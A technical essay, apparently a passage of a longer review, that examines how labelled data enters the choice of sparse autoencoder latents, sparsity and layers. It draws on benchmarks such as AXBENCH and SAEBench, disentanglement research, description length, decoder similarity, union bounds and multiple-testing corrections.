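Perez and colleagues found much the same with ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 labelled examples. Settings chosen with the full validation labels averaged 77.2 across eight language tasks. Settings chosen by cross-validation on the 32 examples averaged 73.0, slightly below the 73.9 of an average setting, and left ADAPET behind two older methods it had appeared to beat. Results described as "zero-shot" could also depend on labels. OpenAI's image model CLIP had a high zero-shot score on the ImageNet dataset, but they found from the public code that its developers had tuned the prompts and class names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

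These results seem to conflict with the parsing study, in which 15 examples were plenty for tuning. The difference is probably that some versions of ON-LSTM were far worse than others, while the prompts were closer in quality. Each parsed sentence also contains many phrases to check, whereas each question has only one answer. Picking an SAE latent may involve both easy and hard comparisons. Almost every latent in a dictionary is useless for detecting baseball, so a few labels should be enough to discard most of them, but finding the best of several decent baseball latents could take far more.

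Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, still describe tuning in semi-supervised learning as unstandardised. They warn that tuning on held-out labels risks leakage, and they choose their own settings with criteria that need no labels. They then compare four semi-supervised methods with light fine-tuning on the labelled images alone, using two pretrained vision models and two fine-tuning techniques. Fine-tuning on the labelled images alone has the higher average accuracy in 13 of the 16 comparisons, so the earlier finding that baselines are underrated also holds for these newer models. Unlabelled images can still help, since a method of their own, which pools predictions from several fine-tuned models, does better than labels alone in all four combinations of model and technique.

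Work on SAEs is just as uneven: Liu and colleagues ran an equal-label comparison, and the Phi-3 refusal study did not.

### What selection labels are worth in AXBENCH

In January 2025 Wu and colleagues published a comparison close to the second parsing protocol. They used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, and for each layer they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Every concept therefore began as the description of an actual latent, which should help the SAE.

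Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that include the concept, and the other 72 are ordinary responses from the Gemma model. The detection test uses about 72 further examples per concept and is harder, because some of its negatives contain a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, Gemma answers ten instructions at 14 strengths with each method, and the judge's ratings on five of those instructions determine which strength is used.

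The SAE appears twice in the results. The row called SAE uses the latent whose description supplied the concept. The row called SAE-A ignores the description, computes the AUROC of every latent on the 144 training examples and takes the highest. The dictionary and the test are identical, so the difference between the rows measures what the labels contribute through selection. These are the averages over the four places:

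| Method | Use of the 144 labelled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Choosing the latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference-in-means | Averaging activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Training a classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training a direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Bag of words | Training a classifier on word counts | 0.914 | – |

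Choosing the latent with labels raised the detection score by 0.222, to 0.917. The described latent put 30.5% of positive–negative pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.3% for the re-chosen latent and 5.8% for difference-in-means, so the labels closed about nine tenths of the gap to difference-in-means. They helped at all four places, by between 0.156 and 0.293. Reporting 0.917 as the score of an unsupervised method would credit the dictionary with the gain from labels. With equal labels, difference-in-means still scored higher at all four places, by at most 0.035.

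The size of the gap also depends on the quality of the descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions lean towards single words and miss more abstract ideas, and they attribute part of the SAE's poor performance to this. Better descriptions would raise the 0.695 and leave less for labels to add. So 0.222 is the gain from using 144 labels instead of relying on the descriptions available in late 2024.

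The bag-of-words classifier counts words in the text and doesn't use the model's activations, yet with the same 144 examples it comes within 0.003 of SAE-A and 0.028 of difference-in-means. Wu and colleagues included it because text written by a language model has statistical patterns that a classifier can exploit. An equal-label comparison can show that one method uses the labels better than another, but here it can't show that either needed access to the model.

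Using labels to select latents did not improve steering. SAE-A scored 0.008 lower than SAE and was behind at three of the four places. SAE also used supervision here, because choosing its steering strength took 70 judged responses per concept, and the judge's ratings work as labels. But SAE-A's strength was chosen in the same way, so comparing the two still isolates the choice of latent.

The linear probe was trained on all 144 labels and was nearly the best detector, but it steered worse than a latent that had not been fitted to any labels. Again, how well a method detects a concept is a weak guide to how well it produces it. ReFT-r1, which is also trained to make the model write the positive examples, scored 0.543 with the same data. The probe's result is a problem for the simple view that labels make a method better. It also shows that researchers can make an SAE look better by choosing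 a weak supervised baseline, since the SAE would have won if the probe had been the equal-label baseline. Difference-in-means did beat the described latent, in 58.7% of comparisons according to the results table (61.6% according to the text), but at layer 31 of the larger model it won only 52.2%, which is close to a tie. Jørgensen and Hansen's higher steering scores a year later came from a pipeline that used labels in more places, so they don't contradict these results.

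Wu and colleagues also weakened the argument from sharing a public dictionary. They put the cost of generating 144 examples for a concept at about $0.008, so labelled data for 16,000 concepts would cost roughly $130. They built and released supervised dictionaries of about that size. They then trained a language model to turn a concept's description directly into a ReFT-r1 direction and tested it on concepts it had not seen. Detection at layer 20 barely fell, while steering fell from 0.509 to 0.415 on the smaller model and from 0.630 to 0.466 on the larger. Both reduced scores are more than double the SAE's at the same layers. Someone still has to list the concepts for a supervised dictionary, and here the list came from SAE latents.

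All of these scores are for 144 labels. Wu and colleagues varied the number of examples for ReFT-r1 from 6 to 144 on ten concepts, and found that performance eventually levelled off. They did not do the same for SAE-A. The parsing results suggest that a search over latents would compare best with 6 or 12 examples, because a direction averaged from so few texts is likely to be noisy.

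## The case for choosing sparsity and layer without labels

Shi and colleagues' stricter protocol for parsers, which uses labels only to grade the finished system, can easily be applied to SAEs. Someone has to choose a layer, a width, an L0 and a training run before anyone can look for a baseball latent. On the third view, an SAE has discovered a concept without supervision only if the researcher made those choices without labels too. The researcher can then use labels to grade the dictionary, and to help name a latent if they disclose it, but can't change the settings after seeing the grades.

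Supporters of the lookup view have reason to accept this rule, because their argument depends on the dictionary being finished before anyone uses labels. If a team trains thirty SAEs, scores each on labelled examples and keeps the best, it has used labels to choose the dictionary that everyone else searches.

### Why tuning on the final score biases a study

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, argued for this rule in the older field of disentanglement research. That field mostly uses variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. Researchers hope that each number will track one factor in the images, such as an object's shape, colour or position. VAEs train without labels, but computing the usual disentanglement scores means comparing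 those numbers with the true factors, which requires many labels.

Locatello and colleagues argue that these scores should not be used to choose the model. They point out that anyone who has the labels could train on them, so the result needs a supervised comparison. Perez and colleagues later made the same argument. Locatello and colleagues also object to fixing a list of settings in advance and then reporting that one setting, with one random seed, scores well. Such a result proves that the list contains a good model, but a practitioner without labels still can't identify it.

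The size of the bias depends on how much the settings affect the scores. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six regularisation strengths per method, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the seed, which only sets random elements of training such as the starting weights. The seed mattered enough that a model with a bad setting often outscored one with a good setting. Keeping the top scorer from 50 seeds could therefore raise the score as much as inventing a better method.

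Tuning settings on one data set and using them on another didn't help much. Locatello and colleagues picked the best setting for one seed, then compared it with a randomly chosen model. With a new seed but the same data and score, the tuned setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. On a different data set the figure was 59.3%, and with a different score as well it was 54.9%, only a little better than chance. Jørgensen and Hansen relied on this kind of transfer when they tuned on some Stack Exchange forums and tested on others, although forums probably have more in common than sets of toy images do.

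Locatello and colleagues prove that data alone cannot identify the disentangled representation unless the researcher adds assumptions. For example, if two independent factors each follow a standard normal distribution, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates that are also independent and standard normal. These coordinates can generate exactly the same images, but each one mixes both factors. Assuming sparsity can help distinguish the original factors from such mixtures, because mixing features that are mostly zero usually gives coordinates that are zero less often. This gives SAEs an advantage over VAEs, as long as the assumed sparsity is about right.

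### Agreement between retrained models

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to rank VAEs without labels and tests it on models trained by Locatello and colleagues. The method, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), assumes that good models resemble one another while bad models go wrong in different ways. Earlier theory supports this for VAEs, which tend to learn the same disentangled representation apart from the order and sign of the latents.

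1. Train several models at each setting, differing only in their seed.
2. Pair each model with others trained at the same setting.
3. Run both models of a pair on the same images and measure the similarity $R(a,b)$, ignoring sign, between each latent $a$ of one and each latent $b$ of the other. Turn these similarities into one score for the pair.
4. Give each model the median of its pair scores.

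With $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the number of informative latents in the two models, the pair score is

$$\text{UDR} = \frac{1}{d_1+d_2}\left[\sum_b \frac{(\max_a R(a,b))^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)} + \sum_a \frac{(\max_b R(a,b))^2}{\sum_b R(a,b)}\right],$$

where the outer sums cover only informative latents. The formula rewards one-to-one matches. Take two models with two latents each. If each latent has a similarity of 0.9 with one partner and 0 with the other, every term is $0.81/0.9$ and the score is 0.9. If all four similarities are 0.6, every term is $0.36/1.2$ and the score drops to 0.3.

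Across the models for which labels existed, UDR's ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four labelled scores. Comparing models across settings as well as within them raised this to 0.60. A ranking with that correlation can still lead to a bad choice, but the labelled scores correlated with each other at only 0.67. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of *Challenging Common Assumptions*, also reports that the labelled scores do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. Choosing without labels therefore loses less than the 0.60 correlation suggests. UDR was also slightly better at predicting the fairness of classifiers built on the models, with a correlation of 0.80 against 0.72 for the labelled scores.

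Labelled scores also accept only one way of dividing up the factors, a weakness that UDR avoids. A person might describe a colour by hue and saturation, or by its amounts of red, green and blue, and a model that learns one description scores lower if the labels use the other.

Duan and colleagues list several problems with UDR. It can't identify a single good model among bad ones, it tends to favour models that learn fewer factors cleanly over models that learn them all, and it requires many training runs. They also warn that good models may not resemble each other outside the VAE family. This is a serious worry for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. Agreement could still show that one setting is more stable than another, but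 stable dictionaries may all be wrong in the same way.

### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. For each token, the sender has to say which latents fired and how strongly. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each activation value, the message needs at most about

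$$\text{DL} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits}.$$

A wider dictionary can describe a token with fewer latents, but identifying each latent takes more bits. Choosing a dictionary by sparsity alone ignores those extra bits, and would lead to ever wider dictionaries until each activation in the data had its own latent.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A public SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active per token, uses 7 bits for each active latent's value and 14.6 to identify the latent, which gives $65 \times (7 + 14.6)$, or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. They give 13,993 bits for the extreme case of one latent per possible text, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits. The public SAE still has the shortest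 message, though by a much smaller margin, and it reconstructs the activations imperfectly, while the other two codes lose nothing.

To choose an SAE this way, a researcher first sets the largest reconstruction error they will accept and trains SAEs of various widths and sparsities that stay within that limit. They then round the activation values as coarsely as the limit allows, compute the message length from how often each latent takes each value, and keep the SAE with the shortest message.

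The criterion can also discourage needless feature splitting. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently. An SAE can learn two latents, or it can learn three that never fire together, one each for A without B, B without A, and both. The three-latent version always has the lower L0, here 0.19 against 0.20, but its message is longer, at 0.954 bits per token against 0.938. Minimising description length therefore selects the two-latent version. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of tokens, the three-latent version takes 0.685 bits per token and the two-latent version still takes 0.938, so adding the third latent shortens the description.

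The only SAEs trained in the paper are small ones for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The shortest message came from an SAE whose latents looked like pen strokes. The latents of wider, sparser SAEs resembled whole digits, and those of denser ones resembled small fragments. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged these resemblances by eye and did not check the ranking by message length against a labelled score, so there is no figure to compare with UDR's 0.54.

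### Decoder similarity as a guide to L0

Description length also has a practical limit, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, point out. It compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, but changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error. Their own criterion deals with exactly that case. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions in a dictionary of $h$ latents:

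$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(W_{\text{dec},i}, W_{\text{dec},j})\right|.$$

An SAE with too few active latents tends to mix features that occur together. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of tokens, features 1 and 2 occur together on another 40%, both have size 1, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. A latent that points purely along feature 1 misses feature 2 whenever it appears, which gives an average squared error of 0.4. A latent whose direction mixes features 1 and 2 in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 is slightly wrong every time, but its average squared error is 0.154, so training favours the mixture. In a full dictionary, many latents pick up parts of the same common features, so their directions become more alike and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises.

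Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked this on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. SAEs with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at that L0. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. Starting with L0 too low and raising it during training didn't fully undo the mixing.

The true L0 is unknown for real language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing on more than 100 labelled tasks. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. In both, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked at about the same place. The match is encouraging, but it depends on how the curve is read. On Gemma, the lowest point lay in a wide, shallow stretch at higher L0, so the rule that works is to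 look for the bend just before the steep rise. Labelled scores helped to establish that rule, but this seems acceptable by the standard used earlier for dictionary design, since a user can apply the rule to a new model without new labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust $c_{\text{dec}}$ more for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the best one.

They conclude that most public SAEs are too sparse, with an L0 below 100 very common, and suspect that this explains some of the disappointing steering results. But Jørgensen and Hansen, as already described, got steering scores near LoRA's from dictionaries with only 10 or 11 active latents per token. This doesn't refute the theory, because they used a larger model and later layers, and kept only the latents that worked best. Their result suggests, though, that a dictionary can be badly mixed on average and still contain good latents for broad topics.

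### What labelled tuning gains

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard set of tests for SAEs, and six of its eight metrics need labels. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues used these metrics to score more than 200 SAEs they had trained, which covered seven designs and had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000.

| Metric | What it checks | Labels | L0 that tends to do best |
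|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from the reconstruction | None | High |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent and predict when it fires | Model's judgement | Often low |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can classify text | 35 classification tasks | Moderate |
| Absorption | Whether a "starts with S" latent misses some words starting with S | First letters | High |
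| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether zeroing gender latents fixes a biased job classifier | Job and gender | Moderate |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether zeroing one class's latents harms only that class's probe | Classes | Above 400 |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan without changing its language | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates | High |
| Unlearning | Whether the model can lose dangerous biology but keep other knowledge | Texts to forget and keep, exam questions | – |

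No L0 is best for everything. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is lower than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's figure of about 200. A researcher who tunes on TPP will get a much denser dictionary than one who tunes on SCR, although both tests are supposed to measure how well an SAE separates concepts.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct better and have latents that are easier to describe, but most designs get worse on absorption and SCR as width increases. The exception is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns concepts at several levels of generality. It did best on five of the eight metrics at an L0 of 40 to 200, but reconstructed slightly worse than the other designs. Someone choosing by reconstruction alone would have rejected it, so labels can help when choosing between very different designs.

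Tuning sparsity seems to bring only a small gain compared with using labels to choose the latent, at least for probing. Karvonen and colleagues say that probing scores fell within a narrow range across designs, widths and sparsities. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 10 into the thousands at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, F1 stayed roughly between 0.78 and 0.84. In AXBENCH, choosing the latent with labels raised AUROC by 0.222. The comparison is rough, since one result is F1 with 16 latents and the other is AUROC with one, but it suggests that most of the benefit of labels comes from picking the latent and that little may be lost by setting L0 without them.

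Small gains are also hard to tell from noise. Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, audited its metrics in 2026. He ran each metric five times on the same SAE and calculated how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be more than noise. For the most reliable probing test, which uses 113 data sets, the threshold was 0.004 with one latent. For TPP with 50 latents zeroed, it was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

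Chanin then trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measurements separated the versions with confidence, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures, which need no labels. On nine other measurements, a different version scored best with each seed. A researcher who tuned the setting on one of those nine, using one seed, would have chosen at random while believing that labels had guided the choice. Locatello and colleagues had found much the same for VAEs eight years earlier.

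*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studies indirect object identification and builds supervised dictionaries from labels for the task's known attributes, such as the name of the person who receives something. These dictionaries approximate the activations with as few as three active features, and changing one attribute requires swapping only one feature for another. Makelov later reported that SAEs chosen by a heuristic matched these supervised features. The match supports unsupervised discovery if the heuristic uses activations alone. If it also needs labels identifying the indirect object, the result shows only that a good SAE was among the candidates, and Locatello and colleagues' objection about models that cannot be found without labels applies.

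### Choosing a layer

Layer can matter more than sparsity, and label-free criteria help least with choosing it. In AXBENCH, moving from layer 20 to layer 31 of the larger Gemma model roughly halved the steering score of difference-in-means and cut ReFT-r1's by more than a third, while LoRA's barely changed. ReFT-r1 beats LoRA at layer 20 but clearly loses to it at layer 31, and readers would miss this if a paper reported only the best layer.

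Two layers don't show the full spread across layers, and the SAE studies above add little. SAEBench uses one middle layer in each of its two models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only a few layers because training a range of SAEs at every layer would have taken too much compute.

O'Brien and colleagues chose a layer without labels by taking the one with the lowest training loss. But activations usually grow larger in later layers, and the squared error in reconstructing them grows too, unless researchers rescale the activations first, as Karvonen and colleagues do. Even with rescaling, the layer with the lowest loss is the one that is easiest to compress, which may not be the one where the model represents refusal. Description length has the same weakness, and the evidence for $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't show that its values are comparable between layers. It is safer to fix the layer by a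 rule before seeing any scores, or to report every layer tried.

### When a label-free criterion picks the wrong model

An obvious objection to the third view is that a researcher who doesn't look at labels may keep a bad dictionary. Locatello and colleagues give this objection some support. They tried choosing VAEs by reconstruction error, the training objective and two other quantities that need no labels, and found no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Duan and colleagues did better on the same kind of model, so the failure was specific to those criteria, but nobody could have known that without labelled data.

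For SAEs, reconstruction error can be lower for a worse dictionary. On the artificial data with 11 active features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited a perfect dictionary to five active latents and compared it with an SAE trained under the same limit. The trained SAE had mixed-up latents, yet its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the perfect dictionary. Reconstruction was also the most repeatable measure in Chanin's audit, so repeatability doesn't guarantee that a measure ranks the better dictionary higher.

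Labelled scores can mislead in the same way. Chanin built a perfect dictionary for artificial data, and it scored lower on SCR at its usual setting than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents zeroed, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, so anyone tuning on them would conclude that it was better not to train the SAE. Sparse probing was much more reliable. On most tasks involving features the SAE could have learned, its scores had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 with the true quality of the dictionary. This makes Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's check of $c_{\text{dec}}$ more credible, because they used a probing benchmark of this kind.

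Using several criteria instead of one can reduce the risk. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 protocol for semi-supervised learning uses seven that need no labels. For SAEs, $c_{\text{dec}}$ can detect an L0 that is too low, description length can detect a needlessly wide dictionary, and disagreement between seeds can reveal an unstable result. These criteria seem more reliable for rejecting bad settings than for ranking good ones, but choosing the wrong SAE does little harm if the remaining ones differ by only a few hundredths on a labelled score.

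A team that only wants a detector of harmful prompts has no reason to choose L0 and layer without labels. It can tune both on its labelled prompts, as long as it doesn't call the result unsupervised and gives the same prompts to the probe it compares against.

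## How much a search over latents can learn from labels

A search over a dictionary can only return an item from a fixed list, and the length of the list limits how much the result can depend on the labels. If $L$ is the labelled data, $j(L)$ the latent chosen with it and $M$ the number of latents, then

$$I(L;\, j(L)) \le \log_2 M,$$

where $I$ is the information, in bits, that the choice carries about the labels. A dictionary of 16,384 latents allows at most 14 bits. The 144 labelled examples per concept that Wu and colleagues supply hold up to 144 bits, since each is a yes or a no, so a search that returns one latent discards at least nine tenths of that information.

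The number of bits grows slowly as the search widens. Choosing five latents instead of one takes $\log_2 \binom{16384}{5}$, or about 63 bits. Korznikov and colleagues train dictionaries at five sparsity levels on a model with 26 layers. Searching all five levels at every layer would mean choosing among 130 dictionaries, which adds about 7 bits. Jørgensen and Hansen's 19 cut-offs per latent add about 4. The total gets large only when the method combines many latents. Liu and colleagues add together at least 100, and picking 100 from a dictionary of this size takes about 875 bits, not counting the choice of weights.

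### A bound on the error of every latent at once

Few bits also mean limited overfitting. Suppose each latent predicts that the concept is present whenever it fires. Let $q_j$ be the true accuracy of latent $j$ on new examples and $\hat{q}_j$ its measured accuracy on $n$ independent labelled ones. For one latent named in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, which Oliver and colleagues applied to validation sets, limits the chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. A search needs a limit for all the latents together, because nobody knows beforehand which one will win. The chance that at least one of $M$ events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so

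$$P\big(\text{some } j \text{ has } |\hat{q}_j - q_j| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every latent's measured accuracy lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. For $M = 16{,}384$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the logarithm is 13.4, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.22 at $n = 144$ and 0.08 at $n = 1{,}000$. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses a dictionary of exactly this size with 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning, and at $n = 2{,}000$ the figure drops to 0.06.

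The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of $M$, so a much longer list of latents needs few extra labels, while halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many. The selected latent's true accuracy can fall short of the best latent's by at most $2\varepsilon$. With 144 labels that is 43 points, a weak guarantee, but this is a worst-case bound and typical errors are smaller.

The bound applies to any average of yes-or-no outcomes, including the refusal rates that O'Brien and colleagues measured for 52 latents. Even if only half of their 250 prompts were unsafe, each measured rate on unsafe prompts would be within about 17 points of its true value, an error much smaller than the 38-point rise they reported.

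### The best of 16,384 useless latents

A search over many latents can find one that looks accurate even when none of them is related to the concept. Suppose that half the examples have the concept, and that each latent fires on a random half of the examples, independently of the labels and of the other latents. The number of correct answers for each latent is then binomial with probability one half, so its accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or 4.2 points at $n = 144$. The most accurate of 16,384 such latents is on average almost four standard deviations above the mean, so it appears about 66% accurate. At $n = 1{,}000$, the standard deviation is 1.6 points and the best latent appears about 56% accurate.

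| Search | Bits | $\varepsilon$, 144 labels | $\varepsilon$, 1,000 labels | Best useless latent, 144 labels | Best useless latent, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, named in advance | 0 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 50% | 50% |
| One of 16,384 | 14 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 66% | 56% |
| One of 16,384 in each of 130 dictionaries | 21 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 71% | 58% |
| Five of 16,384, combined by a fixed rule | 63 | 0.41 | 0.15 | – | – |

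Real latents are not independent. Feature splitting produces groups of latents that fire on much the same texts, so the search has fewer separate chances to find a useless latent that matches the labels by luck. If the 16,384 latents were really 1,000 groups of identical copies, the best useless latent would appear about 63% accurate at 144 labels. The union bound holds under any dependence, so $\varepsilon$ is still valid when latents are correlated, but it is larger than necessary.

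Most latents also fire on far fewer than half of all texts, which keeps their accuracy close to 50%. If every latent fired on a random 1% of examples, the best of them would appear only about 54% accurate at $n = 144$. Chance inflates precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, much more. Among 16,384 such latents, about six would look like perfect detectors by chance, firing on five or more positive examples and no negative ones.

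Testing on new examples exposes these accidents. In the null case, the winner's accuracy on new examples averages 50% because their labels were not used to choose it, and the error bound for the new score is the same as for a single latent. Shuffling the labels can also be used to estimate the inflation, but the search has to be rerun on every shuffle. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), which studies model selection in general, compared the two ways of shuffling with eight candidates. False positives occurred 24% of the time when labels were shuffled only for the winner, and 4% when the whole search was repeated.

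Testing the chosen latent on fresh data corrects its score, but labels still guided the choice. A latent drawn at random would almost certainly have scored about 50%.

### When a short list needs fewer labels than a probe

The lookup view is right that a search takes few bits from the labels, and this can be an advantage. Suppose one latent in the 16,384 is 95% accurate and the others are useless in the way just described. With only 30 labelled examples, the good latent typically gets 28 or 29 right. A useless latent has about one chance in two million of getting at least 28 right, so even among 16,383 of them, one rarely scores that high. The good latent scores higher than all the others about 96% of the time.

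A linear probe on the same model has much more freedom to fit the labels. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 latents, 32 for each of the 2,304 activation dimensions, and a probe has one weight per dimension. If the activation vectors of 144 examples are linearly independent, a probe can fit any labelling of them, even a random one. It can then reach 100% accuracy on its training examples when there is nothing to learn, whereas the best uninformative latent reaches about 66%.

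A probe doesn't need thousands of labels. Researchers usually penalise large weights, and finding a difference-in-means direction involves no search. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, 144 examples were enough for the probe to detect concepts slightly better than the chosen latent did, probably because the dictionary limited how well any single latent could do. A search can't do better than the best latent on its list, however many labels it gets, while a probe can keep improving. The advantage of a short list should therefore be greatest with a few dozen labels, provided the list contains a good latent, and should shrink as labels are added. The parsers that Shi and colleagues tuned followed this pattern.

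The search is harder when several latents are good. A researcher needs about 760 labelled examples to have a 95% chance of picking a latent with 95% accuracy over one with 93%, if the two make their mistakes independently. Picking the wrong one lowers accuracy by only two percentage points, which hardly matters for a detector. The mistake matters much more if the researcher then claims that the chosen latent is where the model represents baseball.

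These calculations assume that nobody used the labels before the dictionary was fixed. If the labelled texts also helped to train the autoencoder, or if someone looked at the scores and retrained it, the list grows from 16,384 latents to every latent in every dictionary that other labels might have led to, and usually nobody can count those.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how useful the chosen latent is. Specifying a latent picked at random takes 14 bits too, but that latent is useless. With labels, the 14 bits specify a latent chosen for how well it detects the target, which is how so little information could improve detection so much in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The count is also the same for good and bad dictionaries of equal size. Korznikov and colleagues build dictionaries whose directions are random and frozen, and choosing a latent from one of those takes as many bits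 as choosing one from a trained dictionary.

### Corrections for testing thousands of latents

To list all the latents related to a concept, many researchers compute a p-value for each latent, which is the chance that an unrelated latent would show a difference at least as large. Testing every latent at the usual 5% level can produce mostly false findings. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives the example of an experiment with about 10,000 latents, 100 of which respond to the treatment. Even if the tests catch all 100, they also flag 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 latents, so 83% of the 595 findings are false.

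Statisticians have several corrections for this, and they differ in what they limit:

- Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/M$, the next with $\alpha/(M-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first failure.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th is at most $kq/M$, and accepts the first $k$. Its standard guarantee needs independent tests or certain kinds of dependence.
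- Control of the k-familywise error rate limits the chance of $k$ or more false findings, for a $k$ that the researcher chooses.

Carlson, an economist who uses SAEs to study answers to open-ended survey questions, chooses the k-familywise rate. He doesn't rely on the usual false discovery guarantees because his latents depend on one another in complicated ways, and he finds a ban on any false finding too strict for exploration. He marks each latent as present or absent in each answer and compares the treatment and control groups. He then resamples the data to estimate how the tests vary together, so he doesn't have to assume the worst possible dependence.

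Carlson proves that the guarantee holds in large samples even with far more latents than answers, as long as $k$ stays small. The method reliably detects effects well above $\sqrt{\log M / n}$, which has the same form as the finite-class bound. The method also shares the bound's main assumption, that the dictionary was built independently of the data under test. Carlson doesn't filter latents by how well they predict the outcome, partly because filtering would give the researcher another choice to manipulate. In reanalyses of data from three published economics studies, he reports recovering known findings, refining others and making new ones. The only labels the tests need are each person's group.

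In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) apply Holm's method to the 24,576 latents of a public SAE for GPT-2 small. They ran the model on 300 indirect-object prompts, 61 of which it failed, and looked for latents that fired differently on failures. If no latent were related to failure, an uncorrected 5% test would still flag about 1,230. With Holm's method, 146 passed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi preferred this method to Benjamini–Hochberg because a person would then read the description of each latent that passed.

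The correction worked as intended, but the 146 findings had one main source. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the "keys" prompts, only five latents passed. Part of that drop is due to the smaller number of failures, which makes any difference harder to detect. When they regenerated the prompts with different random seeds, the top latent also changed, with four different latents coming first across five runs. The top ten in the original run were nearly tied, with values of Cohen's $d$ between 2.66 and 2.93, and 300 examples are too few to rank them reliably. Passing a correction for multiple tests is evidence that a latent is associated with failure, but not that it matters most.

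A logistic regression probe trained with the same labels on the 768 raw activations predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929. The top latent alone scored 0.839, the top 100 scored 0.927, and the whole dictionary, with no selection, scored 0.933. The ranking of latents seems to have used all 300 prompts, including those held out when scoring the classifier, so the figures for selected latents may be a little high.

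### Knockoffs

A p-value for one latent ignores the others, so ten near-copies of a sentiment latent will all pass. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a method that tests whether a latent adds anything to the rest. For every latent it generates a fake one, a "knockoff", designed to have the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the labels. A classifier then trains on the real and fake latents together. If $\beta_j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ are the weights it gives to latent $j$ and to its knockoff, the score is

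$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|.$$

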